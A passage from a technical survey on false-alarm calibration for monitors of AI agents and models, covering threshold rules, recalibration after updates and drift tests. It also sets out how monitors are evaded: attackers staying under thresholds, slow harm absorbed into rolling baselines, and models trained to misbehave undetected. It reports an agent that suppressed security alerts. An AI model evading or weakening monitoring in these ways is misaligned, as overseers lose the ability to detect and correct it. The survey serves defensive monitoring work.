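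Raising an alarm whenever the verifier gives a run less than a 1% chance of success can produce far too many false alarms, even if the verifier's probabilities are exactly right. Suppose it scores 99,000 runs at 0.5% and 1,000 runs at 50%. The first group contains 495 successes and the second 500. The rule raises an alarm on every run in the first group, including 495 of the 995 successful runs, so the false-alarm rate is about 50%. Sadhuka and colleagues use this example to show that the chance of success given a score is different from the chance of an alarm given success.

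E-valuator instead uses the likelihood ratio of the scores so far, comparing failed runs with successful ones. It can't know this ratio directly, so it estimates it with Bayes' rule:

ratio = (P(failure | scores so far) / P(success | scores so far)) × (P(success) / P(failure))

For each step number, the researchers train a simple classifier (a logistic regression) to predict the outcome from all the scores up to that step. If the classifier gives an 80% chance of failure and 60% of runs normally succeed, the ratio is (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.6 / 0.4), or 6. Because the classifiers use the whole sequence of scores, they can learn to distinguish a steady fall from a single low score. Unlike CURA's alarm, they need recorded failures to learn from.

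If the ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would allow an alarm threshold of 1/α without calibration, such as 10 for a 10% budget. Errors in estimating the ratio break that guarantee, so E-valuator records the highest ratio reached in each successful calibration run. With 100 runs, a 10% budget and 95% confidence, it sets the threshold at the 96th lowest of these maximums, which four runs exceed. CURA has the same limit because both methods use the same binomial calculation.

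The experiments covered three agents and six sets of mathematics problems and general or medical questions. Each experiment used 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing. The table shows the results at a 40% budget on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own score, alarm below 40% | 60% | 84% |
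| Estimated ratio with a variant of Ville's threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's own score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The last two methods have the same guarantee, but E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the other. Calibration controls false alarms even when the score is poor, but the share of failures caught depends on how good the score is.

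A monitor that interrupts 31% of successful runs would be useless in most deployments, so this example mainly shows that the method works as intended. Lower false-alarm limits require more calibration data. To stay within 10% overall, the researchers aim for a 9% false-alarm rate and allow a 1% chance that the calibration fails, which requires at least 49 successful calibration runs. With fewer, E-valuator sets the threshold at infinity and never raises an alarm.

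### Intended and actual false-alarm rates

*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small neural network on recorded runs, labelled only with their final outcome, to predict whether a run will fail within a chosen number of steps. Like E-valuator, it takes the highest score in each successful calibration run, but it sets the threshold by a simpler rule called split conformal calibration. With n runs and a false-alarm budget of α, the rule ranks these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold just above the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For 100 runs and a 10% budget, that is the 91st score, so nine runs exceed the threshold, compared with four under the binomial rule.

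The simpler rule catches more failures, but its guarantee is weaker. It keeps the false-alarm rate at or below 10% only on average over the calibration sets a team might have drawn. With 100 runs, about 45% of those sets would give a threshold whose true false-alarm rate is above 10%, compared with 2.4% under the binomial rule.

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that learns only from healthy runs. A small network predicts the measurements for the agent's next step, such as what it will write and how long it will take. Separate CUSUMs add up the prediction errors for the agent's text, its uncertainty and its actions, and the alarm goes off when the highest total passes a threshold. That threshold is the level that the permitted share of healthy runs exceeded, with no correction for sample size.

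| Monitor | What it scores | Threshold rule | Budget | Actual false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURA | Six signals of struggle | Binomial test | 10% | 5.6% on unseen runs |
| E-valuator | Ratio estimated from a verifier's scores | Binomial test | 40% | 31% on HotpotQA |
| PrefixGuard | Predicted risk of failure | Split conformal | 10% | 7.2–9.1% on web tasks, 10.8–13.1% on customer service |
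| Dubey's monitor | Departure from healthy runs | Uncorrected share of healthy runs | 5% where stated | 17% in the main comparison |

On the customer-service benchmark, τ²-Bench, all 18 versions of PrefixGuard exceeded the 10% false-alarm budget. The guarantee covers only the average over calibration sets, so this result doesn't contradict it. All 18 versions also used the same 718 successful runs for calibration and the same 718 for testing, so their results are closer to one unlucky sample than to 18 separate failures. Chance variation in samples of that size could plausibly produce a false-alarm rate of 13%.

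Dubey's 17% is harder to attribute to chance. It is 11 false alarms in 63 healthy runs, and a true rate of 5% would produce about three. The paper doesn't restate the false-alarm budget for this comparison, so it's uncertain how far the rate exceeded it. Small calibration samples may be part of the cause, since Dubey treats 15 healthy runs as the minimum. Even with the threshold set at the highest score among 15 runs, about 1 in 16 new healthy runs would exceed it on average, which is more than 5%.

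Comparisons of recall also need to account for how early the alarms come. At a 10% budget, PrefixGuard caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. One of the older methods that Huang and colleagues tested caught every failure on three of the four benchmarks, but on average its alarms came when the run was at least 92% complete, too late for an operator to do much.

### What happens after the alarm

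Kumar and colleagues tested whether responding to CURA's alarms could rescue failing runs. They reran 70 of the 71 failed tasks at a 20% budget, and the alarm went off in 38. Each time, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, examined the agent's recent work and either wrote a short correction or made the agent plan again. The agent then solved 23 of the 70 tasks.

Having the stronger model plan all 70 tasks from the start also rescued 23, so using alarms rescued the same number with about half as many calls to the stronger model. However, the two approaches intervened differently, and an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without help. The researchers consider 13 of the recoveries in each group consistent with this variation between attempts.

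False alarms cancelled part of the gain. The same threshold flagged 46 of the 290 runs that had originally succeeded, and when the researchers reran those tasks under supervision, the agent failed 8 of them. In two of the eight, the stronger model had not intervened. The number of solved tasks therefore rose by 15, from 290 to 305. Stopping flagged runs outright was much worse. With a threshold tuned to a 10% false-alarm rate, it saved 28% of the agent's output tokens but ended 29 runs that would have succeeded.

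Dubey got fewer false alarms from checks that need no threshold. One recalculates the total in the agent's answer from the data its tools returned, and another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task required. Together, the checks caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms on the 63 healthy runs where the statistical monitor raised 11. Dubey had written the checks after inspecting failures from that set, so a later test on 120 new runs is more informative. In that test, they caught 93% of failures and again raised no false alarms, this time on 64 healthy runs. With 64 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 4.6%, at 95% confidence.

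When a check failed, the software returned the agent to the last step where it had gathered facts, told it which check had failed, and let it continue. This corrected 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 16% when the agent tried again from the same point. Overall success rose from 52% to 73%, and the checks flagged no correct runs, so none were spoiled. Such checks are the better choice where they apply, but they only work on tasks whose answer a program can recompute. They also can't detect when a tool returns a plausible but wrong number.

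### What the guarantee covers

A guaranteed false-alarm rate does not guarantee that a monitor will detect failures. For example, a monitor that raised an alarm on a random 5% of runs would stay within a 10% false-alarm limit but catch only 5% of failures.

The guarantee also applies to the mixture of tasks as a whole, not to each kind of task. At CURA's 10% budget, 10.8% of successful runs that used several applications raised a false alarm, compared with 2.7% in the browser and none of the 20 in the image editor. These groups are small, so the rates are uncertain. But a company that used the agent mainly for work across several applications could exceed its budget even if the calibration was correct. It would need to calibrate on its own mixture of tasks, or separately for each kind.

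Changing the agent has a similar effect. CURA's false-alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues replaced the model that planned the tasks (the next section covers such changes). PrefixGuard was calibrated and tested on runs of tasks that also appeared in its training data, so its results don't show whether it would stay within its false-alarm budget on new tasks.

A budget of 5% or 10% per run is reasonable only when failures are common. A fifth of the OSWorld runs failed, so 30 of CURA's 49 alarms were correct. For the company with a million runs a day, even a 0.1% budget would permit the 1,000 daily false alarms calculated earlier. Guaranteeing that rate would take at least 2,995 successful calibration runs, even if none of them raised an alarm.

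### Successful runs are not always safe

All these methods decide whether an alarm was false by how the run ended or whether the agent's answer was right. If the agent completed the task, an alarm counts as false, even if the agent deleted a file without permission.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of how often this matters. They wrote five rules for the retail tasks in τ²-Bench, for example that a refund must go to the original payment method or to the customer's own gift card, and checked 359 recorded runs against them. The agents broke at least one rule in 19 of the 94 failed runs and in 21 of the 265 successful ones (7.9%). The shop's software rejected an action in all but five of those 21 successful runs.

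Calibrating on successful runs can therefore make a monitor miss the behaviour a safety team wants to find. Suppose a monitor detected rule-breaking perfectly and gave those 21 runs the highest scores. By the usual definition, its false-alarm rate would be 7.9%. With a 5% limit on that rate, split conformal calibration would raise the threshold until only 12 of the 265 runs exceeded it, so the monitor would miss at least 9 of the 21 violations. The binomial rule would allow even fewer alarms.

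The opposite error also occurs. CURA's 71 failures include one run that a content filter stopped and one that scored zero because the benchmark's scoring program crashed. An alarm on either would count as a correct detection, although the agent may have done nothing wrong.

A team can correct this without changing the mathematics, because calibration needs only a set of runs on which an alarm would be a mistake. For a safety monitor, those are runs that a person or a reliable rule has judged harmless, whether or not the agent finished the task. The review has to cover every calibration run. If the team removed unsafe runs only from the high-scoring ones, the low-scoring unsafe runs would remain and make the threshold slightly too low. Reviewing a few hundred runs is feasible for a 10% false-alarm budget, but reviewing the thousands needed for 0.1% would be expensive.

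## What happens to false alarms when normal behaviour changes?

The guarantees in the previous section hold only while new runs resemble the calibration runs, and deployed AI systems are usually nonstationary, meaning that their normal behaviour changes over time. A harmless change can multiply false alarms even if the monitor has not changed. But a team that adjusts the monitor to every change may also prevent it from detecting that the system has become worse.

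### What changes after deployment

Most changes to an AI system's normal behaviour have one of five causes:

- A new model version may write more, work in a different order or produce different internal numbers for the same text. A change of this kind tripled CURA's false-alarm rate.
- A new tool, such as access to email, leads to actions that never appeared in the calibration data.
- New users ask for different things. If a security company becomes a customer, a monitor for cyberattacks will meet many more harmless requests that look like attacks.
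- Longer tasks give the monitor more chances to be wrong, even if its scores don't change. At the 0.1% rate per step used earlier, going from 50 steps to 200 raises the share of harmless runs with a false alarm from 4.9% to 18%.
- Demand varies with the season. An accounting agent may make far more payments at the end of the tax year.

A team knows when it releases a new model, so it can check the monitor that day. Other changes have no known date. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) gives the examples of a camera lens that slowly degrades and of users whose questions to a language model change over time.

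### How a fixed threshold fails

Suppose a monitor's scores on harmless steps follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds 3. This "3-sigma" threshold gives a false-positive rate of 0.135%. If a new model version raises the mean to 1, the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, and the rate rises to 2.3%, about 17 times as high. The rate would rise just as much if the mean stayed at 0 but the standard deviation grew to 1.5, as it might when new users bring more varied tasks.

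A CUSUM is much more sensitive to such changes than a single threshold, because a lasting harmless rise in the scores adds up in the same way as a harmful one. The CUSUM described earlier, which subtracts 0.5 from each score and raises an alarm at 10, averages about 141,000 steps between false alarms while harmless scores average 0. If the harmless mean rises to 0.6, the total tends to rise by 0.1 a step, and the average time between false alarms falls to about 67 steps by Siegmund's formula. After the same rise, a single threshold that also started at 141,000 steps would average about 10,900.

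Normal scores can also fall. If the harmless mean dropped to −1, the 3-sigma threshold's false-positive rate would drop to 0.003%. If the scores of harmful steps fell by the same amount, the monitor would also miss more of them, and the team might mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

### Recalibrating at each release

The obvious remedy is to choose a new threshold whenever the model changes. Activation probes especially need this because they read the model's internal values, which an update can change.

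*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes experiments with a probe whose threshold gave a 5% false-positive rate before a model update. After the update, the probe still ranked prompts in the right order, but the same threshold no longer gave that rate. Updates to a model that had already been through post-training (the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) changed the rate less than updates to a raw model.

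Tests that measure only ranking will miss this failure. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones as often as before, but a 3-sigma threshold produces 17 times as many false alarms.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested unchanged probes on updated models and found that failures depended on the type of update and the type of monitor. One of the mildest updates was activation-aware quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. Across 120 tests, it lowered a measure of ranking accuracy by a median of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no probe met the paper's criterion for operational failure.

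To reset a probe's threshold, a team can run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and choose the threshold that flags the same share as before. This restores the false-positive rate only if the stored prompts resemble those used to validate the original threshold. *Operating-Point Failure* also describes a method that needs no labels, in which the team sets the new threshold to flag the same share of ordinary traffic as the old one, such as the top 0.2%. This works best when the old and updated models score the same traffic. If they score traffic from different weeks, and real attacks increase in between, the method raises the threshold to keep the share at 0.2%.

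Stored prompts are less useful for agents, because a recording of the old agent doesn't show what the new one would do. The team has to run the new agent on a range of tasks and review the results. Based on the sample sizes in the previous section, the team would need at least 2,995 harmless runs for every release to guarantee a 0.1% false-alarm rate.

Skipping this work can push the error rate above its limit. In one test, *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) had a language model answer multiple-choice questions by giving a set of possible answers, which was supposed to leave out the correct answer at most 10% of the time. The researchers then replaced the model with one a third of its size. The new model left out the correct answer 8.9% of the time when they calibrated it on fresh data, and 15.4% of the time when they reused the old model's scores.

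Recalibration restores the false-alarm rate but not necessarily the ability to detect problems. In the CUSUM example, the team could correct for the new harmless mean of 0.6 by subtracting 1.1 from each score instead of 0.5, which would restore the 141,000 steps between false alarms. But if bad steps still average 1, the average detection delay grows from 20 steps to about 300. The delay grows because harmless and bad steps are now harder to tell apart, which changing the threshold can't fix.

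### Baselines that follow the data

Some monitors recalibrate continuously using a rolling baseline. They compare each new score with an average of recent ones, so the threshold rises when normal scores rise. For changes that repeat on a schedule, a team can compare each Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings instead of with Sunday night.

Radar engineers use a similar idea called constant-false-alarm-rate detection, or CFAR. Rain, waves and hills return echoes of their own, and this background differs from place to place. A fixed threshold would therefore raise too many false alarms over a rough sea and miss aircraft over a calm one. A common type of CFAR detector measures the average echo strength at nearby distances and multiplies it by a constant:

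threshold = average of N nearby readings × N × (P^(−1/N) − 1)

P is the false-alarm rate the engineers want for each reading. With 16 nearby readings and a rate of 0.01%, the threshold is about 12.5 times the local average. If the background doubles in strength, the threshold doubles and the false-alarm rate stays at 0.01%. A fixed threshold that gave 0.01% before the change would give 1% after it. The formula is exact for one standard model of background noise, in which the readings are independent and have the same average strength.

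A well-known weakness of CFAR is that it can miss aircraft flying close together. Suppose the background has a strength of 1 and each of two aircraft returns an echo of 50. If one aircraft is among the 16 readings used to judge the other, the average rises to (15 + 50) / 16, or about 4.1. The threshold then rises to about 51, so the detector misses an aircraft it would easily have found alone. An AI monitor that compares each agent with others running at the same time has the same weakness. The comparison can prevent false alarms when an update raises every agent's score, but it can also hide an attack that affects many agents at once.

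A rolling baseline has a similar problem with slow change. Suppose the baseline is an exponentially weighted average that gives each new score a weight of 1%, and the system's deterioration raises its mean score by 0.001 standard deviations a step. The baseline then lags behind the mean by 0.001 / 1%, or 0.1 standard deviations. After 5,000 steps the mean has risen by five standard deviations, and a fixed 3-sigma threshold would raise an alarm on 98% of steps, but a 3-sigma rule based on the rolling baseline would raise one on only about 0.19%, little more than on a stable system.

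The rolling baseline has absorbed a serious deterioration into "normal". A team can guard against this by also comparing scores with a fixed reference from a period that people have reviewed, and by requiring approval before the rolling baseline moves too far from it. This brings back some alarms about harmless change, but only one for each large change instead of one for every odd score. (An attacker can also cause a slow change deliberately, which the next section discusses.)

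### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed a method that adjusts in response to its errors. They designed it for predictions given as a range, such as tomorrow's likely stock-market volatility, where an error means the true value fell outside the range. The same method can adjust a monitor's threshold if false alarms are treated as the errors.

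The monitor keeps a working level, a, and sets its threshold so that a share a of recent harmless scores lies above it. After each step it updates a:

new a = a + γ × (target rate − error)

The error is 1 if the step raised a false alarm and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005. With a target of 1%, a false alarm lowers a by 0.495 percentage points, which raises the threshold. Each step without a false alarm raises a by 0.005 percentage points, so it takes 99 such steps to reverse the effect of one false alarm. The adjustments balance when exactly 1 step in 100 raises a false alarm.

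Gibbs and Candès proved that the long-run error rate approaches the target for any sequence of data, even if the data are dependent or unstable. If a starts at 1%, the average rate after T steps differs from 1% by at most 199 / T. It is therefore at most 3% after 10,000 steps and within 0.02 percentage points of the target after a million.

They tested the method on stock prices and on county results from the 2020 US presidential election, aiming for ranges that were correct 90% of the time. For Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, ranges with a fixed level missed this target during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive ranges stayed near 90%, averaged over two years of trading. In the election test, the fixed ranges missed the target as the counts moved from one time zone to the next, while the adaptive ranges stayed close to it.

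But a long-run average can hide very bad periods. A monitor that flagged every step on one day in a hundred and nothing on the other 99 would also have a false-alarm rate of 1%. The method can behave somewhat like this. Three false alarms in quick succession would push a from 1% to about −0.5%. Below zero, the threshold is infinite, so the monitor would raise no alarms for the next 97 steps or so, whatever the agent did.

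*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream. Gibbs and Candès also showed that the error rate at a given time is typically close to the target if the data change slowly, but that result relies on a simplified model of how the data change.

The method also needs to know promptly whether each alarm was false. If the software counted every alarm as false to avoid waiting for a reviewer, a wave of real attacks would raise the threshold when the monitor was most needed. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* found a related problem in its tests of online conformal prediction, the family this method belongs to. The threshold readjusted during a harmful change, so the output gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

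### Testing whether errors have increased

When data changes, a team can avoid many unnecessary alarms by testing whether the change has made the model perform worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, proposed a test that raises an alarm only if a model's error rate rises by more than a chosen tolerance. The error can be any loss with a known maximum, such as one that assigns 1 to a wrong answer and 0 to a right one. A team could apply the test to a monitor by counting each alarm on a harmless run as an error.

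The test compares two cautious estimates. From labelled examples collected before deployment, it calculates an upper limit on the original error rate. From labelled cases in deployment, it calculates a lower limit on the average error rate so far, using a method that stays valid however often anyone checks it. It raises an alarm when:

lower limit on current error > upper limit on original error + tolerance

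If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This bound holds even if the deployed data keeps changing, as long as the cases are independent of one another. Successive steps in an agent run would not be independent, but separate runs might be.

This caution can make the test miss harmful changes. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 labelled examples from before deployment, which put the upper limit about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If that rate were 10% and the tolerance 5 points, the lower limit would have to exceed 17.5% for the test to raise an alarm. A rise to 17% would count as harmful, but the test would probably never detect it. More labelled examples from before deployment would narrow this gap.

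Averaging over the whole deployment also delays detection. If a model's error rate is 10% for 10,000 cases and then 30%, its average error takes another 6,000 cases to reach 17.5%. To avoid this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, as a CUSUM in effect does. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) analyses another test for harmful change and shows that the test's expected delay is shorter for larger rises in error.

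Podkopaev and Ramdas tried their test on a network that reads handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They altered the images by blurring them, drawing zigzags over them, or shifting and distorting them with an effect called "translate". Only "translate" consistently caused enough errors to raise an alarm, though to a person it looks the least harmful of the three. In a second experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest was consistently harmful. A detector that looks for changes in the images could reasonably have raised an alarm in every case.

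They also showed why conformal test martingales, the rank-based betting tests described earlier, are a poor substitute. In simulations, they gradually changed how common one class of data was. The martingales behaved much the same whether the changes barely affected the model's accuracy or seriously reduced it. The tests reliably detected a change only if it was abrupt and had not been present from the start.

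### Adjusting for harmless change with WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) modifies these martingales so that they adapt to a harmless change in the inputs. It gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble current inputs, whereas an ordinary conformal test weights all calibration examples equally.

Suppose 20% of a company's calibration runs are long tasks and 80% are short ones. 10% of harmless long tasks reach a certain score, but only 0.1% of harmless short ones do, so 2.1% of all harmless runs reach it. If users start assigning more long tasks, so that these make up 60% of runs, the figure rises to 6.0%. An unweighted test would still use 2.1% and gradually accumulate false evidence that something was wrong. To correct this, the test can count each long calibration run three times (60% / 20%) and each short one half a time (40% / 80%), which gives 6.0%.

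WATCH derives the weights from a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. It also runs a second martingale on the inputs alone to determine when to start adapting. Comparing the two martingales helps to diagnose the cause of an alarm. If both respond, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to work. If only the main martingale responds, the relation between inputs and correct answers has probably changed, as it would if a new infection caused different symptoms.

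The false-alarm guarantee holds only if this relation stays the same while the inputs change and the weights are correct. Prinster and colleagues later found that their original proof had also omitted a necessary condition, which they call bag sufficiency. It means that each new observation can depend on which values came before it, but not on their order. The condition holds for the independent cases in their experiments. It would often fail for steps within an agent run, because an agent that reads a file and then deletes it will take a different next step from one that deletes the file and then tries to read it.

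The main test of harmless change used a survey of Americans' medical spending. After 500 cases, the mix of people in the data changed in a way that did not make the model's predicted ranges less reliable. Averaged over 200 repetitions, the ordinary martingale rose past its alarm level and WATCH's did not. In a test with brightened photographs, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm even for the mildest brightening, while WATCH raised one only for the most severe.

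Prinster and colleagues also measured how quickly WATCH detects a harmful change in the relation between inputs and answers. The table gives the average delay, in cases, for WATCH and for Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods. In the first two columns of results, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%. In the last two, the mean time between false alarms is 20,000 cases.

| Data | WATCH, 1% limit | Error test, 1% limit | WATCH, 20,000 cases | Error test, 20,000 cases |
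|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH is three to five times as fast under the 1% limit, but it has a clear advantage on only one dataset under the other limit, which suits a long-running monitor better. Ordinary martingales were about as fast as WATCH throughout, so the weighting reduces unnecessary alarms but doesn't speed up detection. WATCH also tests for a broader kind of change. It responds to unusually small errors as well as large ones, so it could raise an alarm after a change that made the model more accurate.

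The experiments used fairly small neural networks on tables and images. Prinster and colleagues leave language models and agents to future work.

### Tests on language models with few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to language models and reduced its need for labels. A second model supplies provisional answers for many cases, and a few true labels correct for its mistakes:

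estimated error = provisional error on unlabelled cases + (true error − provisional error) on labelled cases

For example, suppose the provisional answers imply an error rate of 12% on the unlabelled cases and 15% on the labelled cases, where the true rate is 20%. The provisional answers are 5 percentage points too low on the labelled cases, so we add 5 points to the 12% and estimate 17%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a better model makes it more precise.

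Zhang and colleagues monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. At each step, the test received one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, they introduced questions that the model couldn't answer correctly, and its average error passed the permitted level at step 280. The new test raised an alarm at about step 500, and the test that used only true labels raised one at step 530. The new test's average alarm time ranged from step 450 to step 509, depending on which model supplied the provisional answers.

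The provisional answers therefore shortened the delay by a useful but modest 12% or so, from 250 steps to 220. In repeated trials without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target at every step. That target is loose, and by default the researchers allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

*Certified Adaptive Refresh* reports a clearer result on a larger set of simulated changes. The study also used multiple-choice questions, and took its limits on acceptable error from a separate labelled audit. By step 5,000, the monitor had raised an alarm in all 210 sequences with a harmful change and in none of the other 240. However, questions with known answers are far easier to label than an agent's actions.

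### When labels are late or missing

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that many detectors use only the inputs because labels usually come too late. Singh found that some of these detectors often raise alarms when nothing has changed.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* presents a test that uses estimated errors. It controlled false alarms on real datasets even though the estimates were imperfect. But Zhang and colleagues point out that label-free guarantees depend on assumptions that are hard to check, and that label-free methods usually need many cases. In their test on increasingly noisy photographs, a different label-free method never raised an alarm, and their own method raised one about 160 steps after the model's average error had passed the limit.

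Monitoring results can be hard to interpret without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) monitored the outputs of safety classifiers, which screen prompts to language models, for change. The reference data were harmless prompts, and the changed data were mostly harmful ones. An alarm could therefore mean only that more users were making harmful requests, which a working classifier should flag. The experiment measured whether the monitor detected a change in scores, but not whether the classifiers had become less accurate.

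Some harmful changes leave no trace in unlabelled data. Suppose a company stops allowing its agents to send customer records to a supplier, but nobody updates the monitor. The agents' instructions and actions and the monitor's scores stay the same, but the correct verdict has changed. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) concludes that no unlabelled diagnostic can detect such changes, so a labelled audit is needed.

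Podkopaev and Ramdas's test still limits false alarms if labels arrive late, but it can't use cases that nobody has labelled. If people typically take 30 days to discover a leak, the test won't detect a rise in leaks for at least that long. The labels must also come from a representative sample. If people label only the runs that raised an alarm, the test can't detect a rise in misses.

When unsafe runs are rare, a rise in false alarms is much easier to detect than a fall in recall, even with a representative sample. If an update doubled the 1,000 daily false alarms at the company with a million runs a day, reviewers would notice within a day. If the update halved the monitor's recall, the company would take far longer to find out, because a random sample of 1,000 runs a day would contain one of the 10 daily unsafe runs only about once every 100 days. The company might therefore raise the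 threshold in response to the false alarms long before it had enough labels to tell whether the monitor was still catching unsafe runs.

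## What happens when the monitored system reacts to the monitor?

Adaptive systems and users change their behaviour because of the monitor, whereas the changes in the previous section, such as new users or a new model version, would have happened without one. Teams usually choose thresholds from passive data, recorded while nobody was trying to avoid an alarm and no alarm interrupted the work. Once systems or users adapt, a monitor with such a threshold can miss far more than its measured recall suggests, even if its false-positive rate stays the same.

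### Users, trained models and blocked agents

A user can learn from refusals roughly what a monitor flags. A monitor that caught 90% of recorded attacks, all by attackers who ignored its threshold, may catch far fewer by an attacker who takes the threshold into account. The attacker's adaptation doesn't change the false-positive rate for everyone else, so the team can't detect the drop in catch rate from the daily number of alarms. Honest users also adapt. A chemist may reword a question after a refusal, which reduces false alarms even though the monitor hasn't improved.

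A model can adapt to its monitor through reinforcement learning. If an alarm lowers the model's reward, training favours behaviour that raises no alarm. The model may stop misbehaving, or it may misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and alarms become rarer in both cases.

An agent can also react within a single run, without intending to evade the monitor. When the monitor blocks a command, the agent tries something else, and passive recordings contain no examples of these later steps. Auto mode brings in the user after three refusals in a row. If errors were independent, its false-positive rate of 0.4% per call would produce three wrong refusals in a row about once in 16 million calls. But suppose a harmless agent responds to each refusal with a similar command, and the classifier wrongly refuses 30% of those. Three wrong refusals in a row would then begin about once in 2,800 calls.

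Blocking can also keep evidence of a real problem from accumulating. In a recording, ten bad steps in a row might push a cumulative test over its limit. If the monitor blocks the first one and the agent returns to harmless work for a while, the total may never reach that limit. A team can measure both effects only by testing the agent with blocking switched on.

Agents can interfere with the alarms themselves. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent suppressed automatic security alerts after it interpreted an instruction not to send Slack messages as applying to those alerts, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

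### How much harm fits below the threshold?

Every method of suppressing false alarms tolerates something, and an adaptive attacker can benefit from whatever it tolerates.

| Tolerance | False alarms it prevents | Harm it can let through |
|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | Harmless steps with fairly high scores | Repeated harm with scores below the threshold |
| Persistence rule | Brief glitches | Harm that ends before the rule is satisfied |
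| Amount a CUSUM subtracts at each step | Ordinary variation | Small harm that continues indefinitely |
| Rolling baseline | Slow, harmless change | Harm that grows slowly |
| Comparison with other agents | Changes that affect every agent | Harm that involves many agents at once |

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, proposed a way to measure this trade-off. They assume an attacker who knows the monitor and its threshold and always stays below it. Recall is then zero at every threshold, so plotting it against the false-positive rate can't show which monitor is better. They instead plot the most harm an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the mean time between false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, the better monitor is the one that permits less harm.

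To find one point on the graph, a team picks a threshold and counts the false alarms on data without attacks. It then calculates the most harmful sequence of readings that would never trigger the alarm.

The two tests compared earlier each average about 141,000 steps between false alarms, but they allow an attacker to do different amounts of harm. Suppose the attacker controls the scores exactly, and the harm done at each step equals the score. With a single threshold of 4.34, the harm over N steps can reach almost 4.34 × N before an alarm. A CUSUM that subtracts 0.5 from each score and raises an alarm at 10 limits the harm to 10 + 0.5 × N. After 100 steps, the limit is 434 for the threshold and 60 for the CUSUM. But the CUSUM allows up to 10.5 in a single step, compared with 4.34 for the threshold, and its limit is lower only from the third step onwards.

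Urbina and colleagues found a similar advantage for cumulative tests in a small water-treatment plant built for research. The attacker falsified a tank's water-level readings to make it overflow. A single threshold could prevent the overflow only if it was set so sensitively that it caused many false alarms. A CUSUM test prevented the overflow and raised a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

That estimate is rough because the researchers ran the plant without attacks for only eight hours, long enough for about three false alarms at that rate. They considered the rate tolerable, but a plant with 100 such monitors would get a false alarm every 1.7 minutes.

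A better model of normal behaviour also reduced the harm an attacker could do. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the filters. This took more than five minutes against the most detailed of three models and less than three minutes against the other two. In an earlier test, a simple model and a CUSUM had detected every attack the researchers tried. They pointed out that these attacks were easy to detect, so the result gave little information about how the monitor would perform against an attacker who adapts.

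This measure is harder to apply to AI agents. Physical laws connect a false water-level reading to the amount of water in the tank, but an agent can leak a password in a step that the monitor gives a very low score. Teams can pay people to look for harmful behaviour that the monitor misses, but the worst case they find may not be the worst possible.

### A limit on cumulative harm

Even thorough testing before release can miss an attack, because the attacker can wait until the testing ends. Inderjeet Singh demonstrated this in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), using a banking agent in the AgentDojo benchmark. The agent passed all 48 of its assessments while the attack was inactive. It then committed 96 security violations in 192 tasks with the attack switched on, and none in 191 tasks without it.

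Singh therefore proposes monitoring the agent throughout deployment and permanently stopping it if an alarm sounds. After each task, a trusted check records whether the agent committed a violation. The team chooses a reference rate p₀, the highest violation rate it will accept as normal, and a limit α on the chance of a false alarm.

The monitor is a mixture of the gamblers described earlier. If the team plans H tasks, it uses H gamblers, each of whom bets on a different violation rate r above p₀. After each task, a gambler's money changes as follows:

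violation: multiply by r / p₀

no violation: multiply by (1 − r) / (1 − p₀)

Each gambler starts with $1, and the alarm sounds when their average wealth reaches 1/α dollars, or $20 if α is 5%. If the chance of a violation on each task, given everything before it, never exceeds p₀, the bets are fair or unfavourable. By Ville's inequality, the chance of ever stopping a harmless deployment is then at most α, even if the tasks aren't independent.

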